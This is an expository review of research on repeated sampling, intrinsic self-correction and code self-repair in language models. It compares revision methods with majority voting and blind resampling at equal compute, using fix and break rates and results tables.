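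The shape of the curve alone doesn't prove that differences in difficulty cause it. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) fits the curves of Brown and colleagues with a beta distribution of difficulty, typically with an exponent of about 0.35, but it also fits them by assuming that all tasks are equally hard and that repeated attempts become less and less independent. The evidence from individual tasks favours difficulty, since Schaeffer and colleagues found the exponential curves that independent attempts would produce, and Bay and Yearick found almost no extra dependence. An exception to the power law also fits this explanation. When researchers repeatedly tried to get models to answer harmful requests, Llama 3 8B complied with every request within the budget. It had no long tail of hard cases, and its curve rose faster than a power law.

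But extrapolating from a few attempts is risky. Kazdan and colleagues point out that the unsolved share may combine a large term that shrinks quickly with a small one that shrinks slowly. Suppose the share after k attempts is 0.5/k + 0.05/k^0.1. A power law drawn through the values at 1 and 10 attempts predicts that 0.2% of tasks will be unsolved after 1,000 attempts, but the actual share is 2.6%. They propose fitting a beta distribution to the number of successes on each task and spending most of the sampling budget on the tasks that look hardest.

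The long tail also affects how to divide attempts among tasks. Each failure lowers the expected value of another blind attempt at the same task, so the best next attempt is at the task with the fewest failures so far. Meir and colleagues simulated two strategies using recorded attempts on 266 of the SWE-bench Lite issues. Trying each unsolved issue once per round took 182 attempts to solve a tenth of the issues, while staying with each issue until it was solved took 6,448. This difference overstates the practical benefit of working in rounds, because few real loops would make up to 250 attempts on one issue before moving on.

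### Tasks with no chance at all

Power-law growth in pass@k is slow, but it has no ceiling below 100%. If a share π₀ of tasks has a success probability of exactly zero, pass@k can't exceed 1 − π₀, however many attempts the model makes. For example, if 20% of tasks on a benchmark are impossible and the rest have a success probability of 0.625, the average is again 50%. Four attempts solve 78% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 63% on the Beta(0.2, 0.2) benchmark. But pass@k never exceeds 80% on the first benchmark, while on the second it reaches 81% after 100 attempts and 92% after 10,000.

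Some formulas therefore include an explicit ceiling. Levi multiplies his curve by a maximum pass@k. *UpBench* (2025), a benchmark built on real freelance jobs, has a similar factor for the share of jobs feasible with the agent's tools, policies and resources. The factor should multiply a curve for only the feasible jobs. If the average already includes impossible jobs as zeros, the factor counts them twice.

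Few tasks have a success probability of exactly zero. As Brown and colleagues note, a model that gives every possible output some probability would eventually solve every task. The exceptions tend to have a cause outside the model. In their GSM8K results, for example, Llama-3-70B-Instruct fell short of 100% because the answer key was wrong for one problem. Eight Pythia models solved none of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts each, but their chances may be tiny rather than zero.

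Eight failures aren't enough to distinguish a hard task from an impossible one, as the previous section showed, and even 128 are not conclusive. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) collected reasoning problems that a language model had failed 128 times out of 128, and another 128 attempts solved about 19.5% of them.

That result would fit a power-law tail with an exponent of about 0.31, close to the estimates for HumanEval, and no impossible problems. It would also fit a mixture in which 73% of the problems are impossible and the rest have a success probability of 0.01. More attempts could distinguish between these explanations. On the power-law tail, the next 256 attempts would again solve 19.5% of the remaining problems, and so would the 512 after that. With the mixture, they would solve about 9% and then less than 1%.

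## Can a model correct itself without outside feedback?

Blind retries help when a verifier can identify the successful attempt. Intrinsic self-correction has no verifier. The model rereads its answer and either changes it or keeps it, and the last version counts, so a revision can replace a correct answer with a wrong one as well as fix a mistake.

### Fixes and breaks

Let A be the accuracy before revision. The break rate b is the share of right answers that the revision turns wrong, and the fix rate f is the share of wrong answers that it turns right. Then

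new accuracy = A(1 − b) + (1 − A)f.

Suppose that when a model revises its answers, it makes 5% of the right ones wrong and corrects 15% of the wrong ones. If it starts at 80% accuracy, it keeps 76 of every 80 right answers and corrects 3 of every 20 wrong ones, so its accuracy falls to 79%. If it starts at 50%, its accuracy rises to 55% (47.5 + 7.5).

Revision helps only if the fixes outnumber the breaks, which means (1 − A)f > Ab, or

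f / b > A / (1 − A).

The right-hand side, the break-even ratio, is 1 at 50% accuracy, 4 at 80% and 19 at 95%, so a more accurate model needs to be more selective in its changes. In the example, f/b is 3, so self-correction raises accuracy if the model starts below 75% and lowers it if the model starts above that.

If the rates stayed constant over many rounds, accuracy would approach f/(f + b), here 75%, whether it started above or below that level. In practice, the rates change because models fix the easiest errors first. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, from SmolLM2-1.7B to Gemini 2.0 Flash, on two question sets with up to five rounds of revision. Open-ended answers improved in the first round or two, then often levelled off or got worse. On multiple-choice questions, the models rarely changed a wrong first answer.

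A model that ignored its first answer and answered again would also fix some mistakes. On the split benchmark, it would correct 9.5% of its wrong answers and make 9.5% of its right ones wrong, leaving accuracy at 50%. The number of answers corrected therefore means little without the number made wrong.

### Gains that came from the answer key

If the loop looks up the correct answer after the first attempt and sends back only wrong answers for revision, no correct answer can become wrong. The model with 80% accuracy then rises to 83% instead of falling to 79%, although its ability to revise is the same.

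Jie Huang, Xinyun Chen and colleagues raised this problem in 2023, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. In Mirzaei's summary, they found that reported gains often came from using the correct answer to decide when to stop revising. Without the correct answer, asking a model to correct itself often lowered its accuracy. It is reasonable to use the correct answer when studying how well a model uses feedback, but a user who already had it wouldn't need to ask the model.

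Ryo Kamoi and colleagues reached a similar view of the wider literature in their 2024 survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* According to Mirzaei, they found that many gains depend on conditions that rarely hold in practice, such as reliable outside feedback. They also objected to unfair evaluations, including comparisons where the gain may come from the prompts rather than any ability to revise. If the first prompt is worse than the revision prompt, the second answer will look like a correction even if the model has found no error.

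### Finding an error and fixing it

Finding an error can be harder than fixing it because the reviewer is the model that made the error. A model that misread the question will probably misread it the same way when it checks its answer, though the repair might be easy if someone pointed to the misread sentence. Chance slips, such as a wrong digit sampled in an otherwise sound calculation, are easier to find because the surrounding text often contradicts them.

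When difficulty is bimodal, most failures are on tasks that the model gets wrong nearly every time, and its review is likely to repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error. Slips account for more of the failures on tasks it usually solves, but a majority vote also removes them, since independent attempts seldom make the same slip. Self-correction is therefore most useful on tasks where the model can recognise an error that it can't reliably avoid.

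Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, tested whether small models could explain their errors when given the right answer. They gave eight open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters questions from five sets covering arithmetic, logic and common sense. When a model got a question wrong, it was shown its own reasoning and the correct answer, and wrote a hint that did not reveal that answer. It then retried the question with the hint. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average, even though the models retried only wrong answers and so could not lose any correct ones. Retrying without a hint would also have solved some of those questions, so the hints may have contributed even less. Longer hints were associated with smaller gains, and many were rambling or repetitive.

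Checking an answer is much easier than generating one in Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. The task is to set variables to true or false so that every clause in a formula holds. A clause such as "x1 or not x5" holds if at least one of its parts is true. One sample problem in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, June 2026) has 19 variables and 40 clauses. There are 524,288 ways to set the variables, but checking any one takes only 40 short steps.

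All five models that Stav and colleagues tested improved on SAT after one revision. Mistral Large went from 35% to 65% and DeepSeek V3.1 from 79% to 93%. The table shows Claude Haiku 4.5's results on SAT and on two harder collections: BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a set of varied reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level academic questions. The fix and break rates are calculated from the published shares of answers that changed.

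| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Before | After | Fix rate | Break rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAT | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| BBEH, short answers | 28.8% | 31.9% | 14% | 24% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| HLE, multiple choice | 11.0% | 13.5% | 12% | 77% |

On SAT, the model tended to change wrong answers and keep right ones. On HLE, it kept only 5 of its 22 right answers, and two unrelated sets of answers with the same scores would share about 3. Its second attempt was therefore close to a fresh guess, and the score could rise only because the first attempt had so few right answers to lose.

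The baseline in this study is a single answer at temperature 0, so the comparison can't show whether the second pass helped more than another attempt would have. The prompts also differ on BBEH. The first asks for just a short answer or a letter, while the revision prompt lets the model "think step by step", which may account for some of the gain.

The same difference complicates another of the study's findings. Two AI judges rated 23 BBEH subtasks for how much reasoning they need and how easily an answer can be checked, and both ratings correlated with the average gain (0.54 and 0.65). But permission to reason should help most on tasks that need a lot of reasoning. Logic-grid puzzles, for example, gained the most (16 points), although the judges rated their answers harder to check than average.

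The SAT result is stronger because so few correct answers became incorrect. Self-checking suits SAT better than the other tasks, but SAT also needs it least, because a few lines of code can check an answer without error.

### The same tokens spent on more attempts

Mirzaei's *Sample More, Reflect Less* (July 2026) supplies the comparison that Stav and colleagues leave out. Mirzaei tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500, a 500-problem selection of competition mathematics. Each model also wrote 16 independent solutions to every question. Mirzaei used these to calculate how accurate a majority vote would be for any number of tokens, then compared each method with a vote that used the same number. This included every token the method generated, including critiques and reflections.

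The seven methods were:

- one written-out solution
- a plan followed by a solution
- Self-Refine, with three rounds of criticism and rewriting
- Reflexion, which retries only if the model judges its answer wrong
- a forced version of Reflexion that always retries three times
- best-of-eight, in which the model picks the best of its own eight solutions
- a debate between three copies of the model

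The 7-billion-parameter model ran only four of these, for 36 comparisons in all. No method was reliably better than the vote. Ten results were reliably worse, though only two remain so under a stricter correction for making 36 comparisons. In all ten, the model inspected its own output. The table gives the gap in percentage points for the three methods that always involve such inspection, and all 18 figures are negative.

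| Model and questions | Self-Refine | Forced Reflexion | Best-of-eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | −6.3 | −5.0 | −7.7 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | −6.3 | −9.0 | −8.1 |
| 3B, GSM8K | −4.7 | −5.3 | −4.9 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | −5.1 | −4.2 | −14.1 |
| 7B, GSM8K | −3.6 | −5.5 | −2.6 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | −6.3 | −10.1 | −2.4 |

Self-Refine had the same accuracy as a single written-out solution in five of the six settings and was 2.6 points less accurate in the sixth. Its three rounds of criticism used about five to six times as many tokens without improving accuracy overall, while voting with the same number of tokens raised accuracy by several points.

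A Reflexion loop can fail to start because the model accepts its first answer. The smallest model got 39 of the GSM8K questions and 81 of the MATH-500 questions wrong, and judged all of those answers correct. It never retried, so it never replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and its score looked respectable for the few tokens it used. The 3-billion-parameter model stopped after its first answer on 77% of the GSM8K questions but only 31% of the MATH-500 questions. A published score for a loop like this means little without the share of tasks on which the loop ran.

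Best-of-eight allows the cleanest test because the model's choice can be compared with a majority vote over the same eight solutions. On GSM8K and MATH-500 respectively, the vote beat the model's choice by 8.0 and 11.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 5.3 and 17.3 at 3 billion, and 2.0 and 1.3 at 7 billion. The gaps at 7 billion are small enough that they could be due to chance. They shrank mainly because the larger model's choice matched the majority answer more often. When the two differed and exactly one was right, the 7-billion-parameter model's choice was right in only 20% of cases on GSM8K and 33% on MATH-500, based on at most 8 and 24 disagreements.

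With 150 questions, the study can reliably detect only differences of about five or six points. It also capped responses at 1,024 tokens, which favours voting on long problems because a vote can still return the right answer when a few solutions are unfinished. On the 109 MATH-500 questions that every method finished at 7 billion parameters, best-of-eight scored 2.7 points higher than the equal-compute vote, while Self-Refine scored 4.5 points lower. The 18 negative results are therefore weaker evidence against picking among solutions than against rewriting them. The results also apply only to small models and to mathematics. Essays and summaries have no most common answer to return, so voting is a weaker alternative to self-criticism there.

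### Revision with extra compute and with equal compute

Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, seem to find the opposite. Their method samples eight solutions and puts each through four rounds in which the model continues or rewrites it, criticises it and corrects it. A majority vote then chooses among the eight results. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 44.6% with this method and 39.0% with a plain vote over eight solutions. Qwen2.5-1.5B's average nearly doubled, from 13.2% to 25.7%.

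Refinement and the plain vote both start from eight solutions, but refinement makes 104 model calls (8 + 8 × 4 × 3) and the plain vote makes 8. The two aren't compared at equal compute, which is acknowledged in the paper. The explicit critique also adds little. On MATH500, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% with the plain vote, 55.6% with rewriting but no critique, and 58.0% with the full method.

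Such a large jump from rewriting suggests that something was wrong with the first answers. In Mirzaei's study, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 58.0% on 150 of the same problems, using a plain vote over eight solutions. The two studies may have used different versions of the model, and they certainly used different prompts. But much of the jump probably came from answers that were incomplete or in the wrong format, which any rewrite might have repaired.

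Two months later, largely the same team ran the comparison at equal compute in *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026). They start from the fact that a revision often changes nothing. The team prompts the model to correct a solution or, if it needs no correction, to copy it exactly. The prompt contains only the question and the current solution, and the model runs at temperature 0, so if the output equals the input, every later round would produce the same text. Such a solution is called a fixed point, and it may be right or wrong.

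The method works as follows.

1. The model samples four solutions and starts revising each of them.
2. If a revision differs from its input, the model revises the new version.
3. If a revision reproduces its input, the solution's answer becomes a final vote, and a new, independent solution takes its place.
4. When the compute runs out, the most common answer wins.

The method speeds up the check by treating the old solution as a guess at the new one and verifying up to 32 tokens at a time. Confirming that a 512-token solution is a fixed point then takes 17 passes through the model instead of 513.

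With Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on MATH500, 49% of first revisions were fixed points. In a version without replacement, the figure was 35% for the four starting solutions. The difference is probably because replacement gives more new solutions to questions whose solutions settle quickly, and these also settle quickly. A loop with a fixed number of rounds would keep using compute to copy solutions that had already settled.

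At equal compute, the method tied with majority voting on three of five mathematics benchmarks and lost on the other two, by up to 7.3 points. On MATH500 both scored 84.6%, though the method used about 16 votes per question and majority voting used about 97. In a test on one graphics chip, the method took 78.5 seconds per question, compared with 176.5 for majority voting. Most of its gain over the four original solutions came from the replacements, which added 3 to 6 points, while revising the originals added at most 2.5.

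The method did better against plain voting when its revisions corrected more wrong answers and spoiled fewer right ones. Across models and benchmarks, its lead over voting correlated at 0.76 with the number of answers corrected minus the number spoiled, per revision. When revisions spoiled more answers than they corrected, voting scored 8.7 points higher on average. The method did worst with the small model Qwen3.5-2B and on LiveBench, a set of logic puzzles and spatial problems, where voting scored up to 20 points higher.

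One rival method in the study kept sampling continuations of the same four solutions in a loop that never stopped. It turned 278 right answers wrong and corrected 218 wrong ones, and its MATH500 accuracy fell from 79.3% to 59.0% as its budget grew.

Revision also scored clearly higher in two settings with Gemma 4 E4B, by 7 to 14.5 points, but the cause was formatting. Only 37% to 41% of the model's samples had the final answer in the required box, compared with 98% to 100% after revision. This supports the suspicion about the earlier paper's near-doubling.

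Models do sometimes make real corrections, though. One MATH500 problem asks what kind of curve an equation describes. In most samples, the answer was "circle". One solution correctly derived the equation of an ellipse but still ended with "circle". Its third revision kept the first 602 tokens and changed the ending to "ellipse". The error was easy to find because the answer contradicted the derivation. Enough other revised solutions also ended with "ellipse" for the method to return the right answer, which plain voting had missed.

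### Checking within one response

All the models in these equal-compute comparisons answered without a long reasoning phase. The Qwen2.5 models were not built for one, and *Adaptive Replay Refinement* switched it off in newer models. A reasoning model often rechecks its steps before answering, so some self-correction happens within a single attempt.

In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (June 2025), Silver, Sun and colleagues measured self-correction by planting errors in models' solutions. A model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model inserted a mistake, such as changing an overtime rate from 1.2 to 1.5 times normal pay, and the first model continued as if the altered text were its own. On GSM8K, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved 89% of problems with a planted error, compared with 96% without one. Llama 3.3 70B fell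 from 96% to 43%, and the small Command R7B from 88% to 11%.

R1 is very good at noticing a slip, and ordinary models have some of the same ability. But a planted error often contradicts the question, and it isn't one the model was inclined to make, so the experiment provides much less evidence about errors that come from a real misunderstanding. It also doesn't compare the extra reasoning with several shorter attempts of the same total length.

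A reasoning model checks its work within its response, which makes its first answer more accurate. A later round of self-correction then has fewer slips to fix and more right answers that it could make wrong. The results of Wan and colleagues fit this. They added one round of Self-Refine on five sets of puzzles and competition problems. Average accuracy fell from 73% to 70% for o3-mini and from 69% to 61% for DeepSeek-R1, while it rose from 34% to 36% for GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. But lower initial accuracy doesn't guarantee a gain, since the weaker GPT-4o mini fell from 30% to 25%.

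R1's largest loss was on Game of 24, where the model must combine four numbers to make 24. Its accuracy dropped from 85% to 52% because revision fixed a third of the wrong answers but broke 45% of the right ones. This is surprising because answers to this task are easy to check. Formatting may again be part of the cause, since a different correction method lowered o3-mini's accuracy from 87% to 0% on the same task.

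Wan and colleagues' own method did better. Before trying again, the model describes the task abstractly, including its variables and constraints, instead of critiquing its answer. Average accuracy rose to 78% for o3-mini and 72% for R1, and from 30% to 54% for GPT-4o mini. Because the first answers were produced without such a description, the gains could come from either correction or better planning. Telling which would require giving the model the same description for its first attempt.

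### Models trained to correct themselves

Training could improve self-correction more directly, by raising the fix rate and lowering the break rate. In SCoRe (2024), Aviral Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning over several turns to improve a model's corrections. ReVISE (2025), by Hyunseok Lee and colleagues, trains a model to check its answer and decide whether to stop or refine it. Other 2025 methods include S²R, which uses reinforcement learning to teach models to verify and correct their answers, and STaSC, which repeatedly fine-tunes small models on data they generate.

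The most relevant evidence is about models judging answers rather than rewriting them. Mirzaei cites a result by Zhang and colleagues in which a model of about 7 billion parameters, trained to verify its own answers, beat majority voting. In Mirzaei's tests, the 7-billion-parameter model without this training only matched majority voting. This suggests that poor self-checking is at least partly due to a lack of training rather than a fixed limit.

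Training a model on corrections can also improve its first answers, which would improve a majority vote as well. A rise in accuracy from the first answer to the second shows only that the model now corrects more answers than it spoils. The second turn is worth its tokens only if the corrected answers are more accurate than a majority vote over fresh answers from the same trained model.

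## Do test results help more than asking again?

A test suite supplies the outside information that intrinsic self-correction lacks. When code fails, the model receives the failing input and the expected output, so self-repair should do better than rewriting without feedback. But tests also help blind resampling, which no longer needs a majority vote because the tests can identify any correct program among the attempts.

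In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of self-repair and independent attempts at equal budget. In their example, a function must return the number of days until the next Sunday. The model's code returns 0 when today is Sunday, but the test expects 7. The model sees the code and the error message, explains the mistake and writes a new version. First attempts and repairs both count towards the budget, and the baseline is the same total number of independent attempts.

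The tasks included APPS, a collection of programming problems up to competition level. With GPT-4, ten first attempts with one repair each had a pass rate 1.05 times that of 20 independent attempts. Two first attempts with ten repairs each had a pass rate 0.97 times that of 22 independent attempts. The total numbers of attempts and repairs were almost equal, so the difference came from the share that were first attempts. GPT-3.5 gained little overall from repair, although on competition-level problems its pass rate was up to 34% higher in relative terms than with independent attempts.

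Olausson and colleagues found it hard to predict where repair would outperform resampling, because both work best on easier tasks. Repair was much more successful with explanations from a stronger model or a person, which suggests that poor feedback was limiting it.

### A placebo for feedback

A retry prompt with test results contains both the failed program and information about the failure, and these may have opposite effects. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) separated the two effects with a placebo, a retry prompt that looks like feedback but omits the cause of the failure. Verma tested Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on the 378 short Python problems of MBPP+, a version of MBPP with many more tests.

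Each model made one attempt per task at temperature 0. It then had up to eight retries at temperature 0.8 on the tasks it had failed, under one of four conditions:

- blind resampling, with only the original prompt
- a placebo, which shows the failed program and a notice that it is incorrect
- test output, which adds the failing input, the expected value and the actual value
- reflection, which also asks the model to diagnose the failure in words before rewriting

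The table gives the share of tasks solved, with the output tokens in brackets.

| Condition | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First attempt only | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Blind resampling | 74.9% (63k) | 77.8% (76k) | 82.0% (49k) |
| Placebo | 68.8% (90k) | 70.9% (89k) | 80.2% (59k) |
| Test output | 68.8% (129k) | 73.5% (84k) | 81.0% (55k) |
| Test output and reflection | 68.8% (345k) | 74.3% (284k) | 82.8% (122k) |

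With the smallest model, self-repair using test output seems to add 12 points, but asking again without test output adds 18. The placebo scored 6.1 points lower than blind resampling at 1.5 billion parameters and 6.9 points lower at 3 billion, more than chance would explain. At 7 billion, the differences could be due to chance.

The differences between test output and the placebo were 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points in favor of test output at the three sizes, and none is statistically reliable. The test output came from the same suite that scored the programs, which should have given it an advantage. Still, a study of this size could easily miss a real benefit of two or three points.

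*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) found that adding test facts to the failed code helped, but only enough to match blind resampling. The study used three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and 290 model-task pairs in which eight earlier attempts had all failed. Each retry method made four new attempts per pair. Blind resampling solved 26 pairs, and showing only the failed code solved 8. Showing the failed code with facts from the test run solved 26, while showing it with generic advice in the same bullet format solved only 11.

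The test facts seem to have cancelled the harm from showing the code, without making repair better than resampling. Their advantage over generic advice is less certain because it reversed in a small separate sample. Training doesn't seem to solve the problem easily. In *Form, Not Content?* (2026), small code models trained on repairs for specific errors did no better than models trained on a placebo in the same format.

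### Anchoring

Verma attributes the harm to anchoring, the tendency of a model shown its failed attempt to produce a near copy of it. Verma measured this by comparing the code in each attempt with the previous attempt's code. Under blind resampling, 2% to 14% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 33% to 68% when the prompt contained the failed program. A near copy of a wrong program is usually wrong too, so many of these retries were wasted.

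Longer prompts alone don't explain the harm, since adding two solved examples from other tasks had no detectable effect. Reflection cut the near-identical retries by about a third compared with plain test output, but it used 2.5 to 5.5 times as many output tokens as resampling and was never reliably more accurate.

Anchoring should do less harm when first attempts are better. A strong model's failed program may need only a small edit, such as a different boundary condition, in which case staying close to the old code matters little, whereas a weak model's program may use the wrong method. Across six configurations, including two sizes of DeepSeek-Coder, the loss from the placebo fell from 13.8 points to 1.9 as first-attempt accuracy rose from 20% to 71% (correlation 0.96).

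Part of that trend arises because a better model has fewer failures to retry. As a share of the tasks each model first failed, the loss is 14% to 18% for the four weakest configurations and 11% and 7% for the two strongest. The correlation drops to about 0.6 on this measure. The loss per failure therefore seems to fall only near 7 billion parameters, and the evidence for that comes from two models.

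Much stronger agents can also follow an existing solution too closely. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave five recent agents, including GPT-6-Sol, code that another agent had submitted as finished even though it failed hidden tests. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the agents' success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower than when they started the same tasks from clean code.

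In 59% to 88% of the failed runs, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start, although the same agents passed most of those tests when they worked from scratch. But unlike a model in a repair loop, these agents had no sign that the work was wrong, and a failing test might have made them question it.

### Evidence in favour of repair

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, April 2026) reported a more favourable result for repair. Models could make up to four repairs per HumanEval problem, and each time they were given the previous program and its error message. For four models, the paper compared the results with five independent attempts. The token counts in brackets include prompts and outputs.

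| Model | First attempt | Self-repair | Five independent attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1% | 76.8% (195k) | 79.9% (219k) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9% | 93.3% (112k) | 90.9% (231k) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6% | 89.6% (155k) | 86.0% (255k) |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8% | 92.7% (102k) | 92.7% (223k) |

Repair matched or beat resampling for three of the four models and used fewer tokens for all four. But repair ran at temperature 0 and resampling at 0.8, so the comparison mixes the effect of feedback with that of temperature, as Arimbur acknowledges. Verma used a temperature of 0.8 for every retry.

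Temperature 0 may produce a better program than a typical random draw, but if the model copies its failed program exactly, the repair loop is stuck at a fixed point like those in the previous section.

Arimbur's token counts include prompt tokens, unlike Verma's. This raises the total for repair more than for resampling, because repair prompts are longer. However, Arimbur's repair loop stopped as soon as a program passed, which lowered its total, while resampling drew all five attempts for every problem. For Llama 3.3 70B, the published counts imply 236 model calls for repair and 820 for resampling.

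Resampling used about 280 tokens per call and repair used about 475. If resampling had also stopped at the first success, it would have needed roughly 80,000 tokens at most, fewer than the 112,000 that repair used. This assumes that its first draws succeeded about as often as attempts at temperature 0. In Verma's study, every condition stopped at the first success.

The 70-billion-parameter model's 2.4-point lead amounts to four problems. With the same repair prompt, that model scored 90.9% after two repairs in the main run and 87.8% in a repeat, so chance variation between runs can be larger than the lead. The two studies therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Resampling did better with the weakest models, and the two methods were close with stronger ones.

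Strong models appear to benefit more on a harder set of tasks. In *ALGOVERI*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (February 2026) asked models to implement 77 textbook algorithms and prove each program correct to an automatic checker. Gemini-3 Flash nearly tripled its pass rate in the language Dafny over 15 rounds of repair. The open model GPT-OSS-120B had almost stopped improving by the third or fourth round.

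Zhao and colleagues compared repair chains with independent attempts at equal compute only for GPT-OSS-120B. The independent attempts did about as well as the chains, and often better than the longest ones. They made no such comparison for Gemini, and blind resampling could produce a similar rise. For example, a model that solves 14% of tasks on the first attempt and has a luck share of 50%, as some models in an earlier section did, would solve about 38% within 15 blind attempts.

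The open model's stall is more informative because the model could solve, from a new start, some of the problems its repair chains were stuck on. One repair chain per problem solved 13.5% of the Dafny problems on average, while ten separate chains solved 28.6%.

### Why some failures recover

*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a 2026 ICML paper, studied how GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repair code on four sets of programming problems. The models made several first attempts at each task and then tried to repair the failures. They were 36 times more likely to repair a failed attempt if another first attempt at the same task had passed.

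This is expected if difficulty is bimodal, because one success shows that the task is within the model's capability. But blind retries would also recover more often on such tasks. If the model makes five first attempts at each task in the earlier Beta(0.2, 0.2) benchmark, a blind retry of a failed attempt succeeds 40% of the time when another first attempt passed and 4% when all five failed, an 11-fold gap. With ten blind retries, the chances of at least one success are 88% and 20%, and the gap shrinks to about fourfold.

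The observed gap is much larger than that, so the tasks may divide more sharply than in this example. If the figure of 36 is a ratio of probabilities, at most 2.8% of failures recovered on tasks where every first attempt had failed, because the other group's recovery rate can't exceed 100%. Ten independent retries, each with about a 0.3% chance of success, would produce a rate about that low.

Anchoring could widen the gap too. When the prompt contained only a critique, about 38% of the attempts that never recovered reproduced the same wrong program for ten rounds. With the full history of earlier repairs, the share was about 49%. Ten copies of one program test only one solution, so a task can look impossible because the model is repeating itself. Pooling different models and benchmarks probably also widens the gap. Giving each failed attempt ten blind retries would show how much of the gap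 comes from the tasks themselves.

The full history did not raise the recovery rate overall, and it lowered the rate by 7.5 points on the competition problems from APPS. This fits with *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, which found that further repair attempts were unlikely to help once an agent had committed to a wrong diagnosis.

In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, the first repair produced 53% of the total gain in the share of tests passed. Blind resampling also progresses fastest early on. On the Beta(0.2, 0.2) benchmark, the first of ten retries accounts for 36% of the newly solved tasks.

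In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) tested up to ten repairs in five programming workflows with three models. Most of the gain came in the first three or four rounds, but the study has no resampling baseline, so it can't show whether a fourth repair is a worse use of tokens than a new attempt.

In that study, when the initial prompt for one tool left out the tests, the first repair multiplied the number of solved tasks almost tenfold on average, compared with a gain of under 5% when the prompt included them. Much of the larger gain probably came from telling the model what the task required.

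### Errors that are easy or hard to repair

Some error messages almost contain the fix. On HumanEval, Arimbur's models repaired about 77% of name errors, which occur when code uses a variable or function that doesn't exist, and 66% of syntax errors. They repaired only about 45% of assertion errors, where the program runs but gives a wrong answer. A failed assertion shows that the logic is wrong but not where. On the shorter problems of MBPP, models repaired about 63% of assertion errors.

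*Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) found the same pattern across four models and two programming languages. The models often fixed syntax and runtime errors quickly, while errors in logic and algorithms persisted. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, kept improving over several rounds, and the others levelled off early.

Repair may not be the best response to name and syntax errors, even though it fixes a high proportion of them. These errors are often slips, and a fresh attempt would avoid many of them. None of these results compares repair with resampling separately for each type of error.

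Some repairs also correct only the format of an answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most in Arimbur's HumanEval test, 17.1 points, partly because its reasoning text had sometimes interfered with extracting its first program. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 0% to 16% on 50 harder problems, where the rules for reading input and printing output had contributed to its early failures.

Models easily fix syntax errors only if they know the language well. In AlgoVeri, Gemini-3 Flash fixed most syntax and type errors in Dafny within a few rounds and then worked on the logic of its proofs. In Verus, which adds proofs to the language Rust, such errors persisted through all 15 rounds. In the proof language Lean, the model often cited theorems that don't exist.

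### Damage to working code

A repair loop can also break working code when it has no tests to show that the code is correct. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) repeatedly asked Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B to find and fix bugs in 800 competition programs. The models received only the current code, without test results or a record of earlier changes.

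In some runs, Gemini started from correct programs and made one small edit at a time at temperature 0. A round broke a working program 29% of the time and repaired a broken one 6% of the time. If those rates stayed constant, the formula from the previous section implies that only 17% of the programs would eventually be correct. Rewriting the whole file broke working programs less often (16.5%), but it also repaired broken ones less often (4%). Some runs never settled, because the model kept making a change and then undoing it.

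Bad advice can also damage code in ways that later repairs don't fix. Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026), in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, gave five models, including GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6, several rounds of incorrect repair instructions. The models then had five rounds to repair the damage using test results and their own diagnoses. Most of the programs never improved on the original buggy version.

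Recovery was much more common when the models started from the original buggy code than when they started from the damaged programs. Jaiswal and colleagues attribute the difference to the starting code, but the two sets of problems also differed. The damaged programs came from problems on which the models had already followed a wrong instruction and made the code worse, so those problems may have been harder. Having the models write new programs for the same problems would show how much the damaged code itself reduced recovery.

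### Fresh starts and reworded tasks

One way to avoid anchoring is to remove the failed program from the prompt but keep some advice. Aphale and Singh tested this in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (November 2026) with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which wrote programs for a simulated robot arm. A lookup table matched each type of failure to a short instruction, such as to grasp the object before lifting it. The model had five retries for each of 252 failed programs, and the scene was reset before each retry.

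| Retry method | Failures recovered |
| --- | --- |
| Blind resampling | 68.3% |
| New program, advice matched to the failure | 85.3% |
| New program, advice from a different type of failure | 86.1% |
| New program, one fixed piece of advice per task | 86.1% |
| Edit of the failed program, matched advice | 21.4% |

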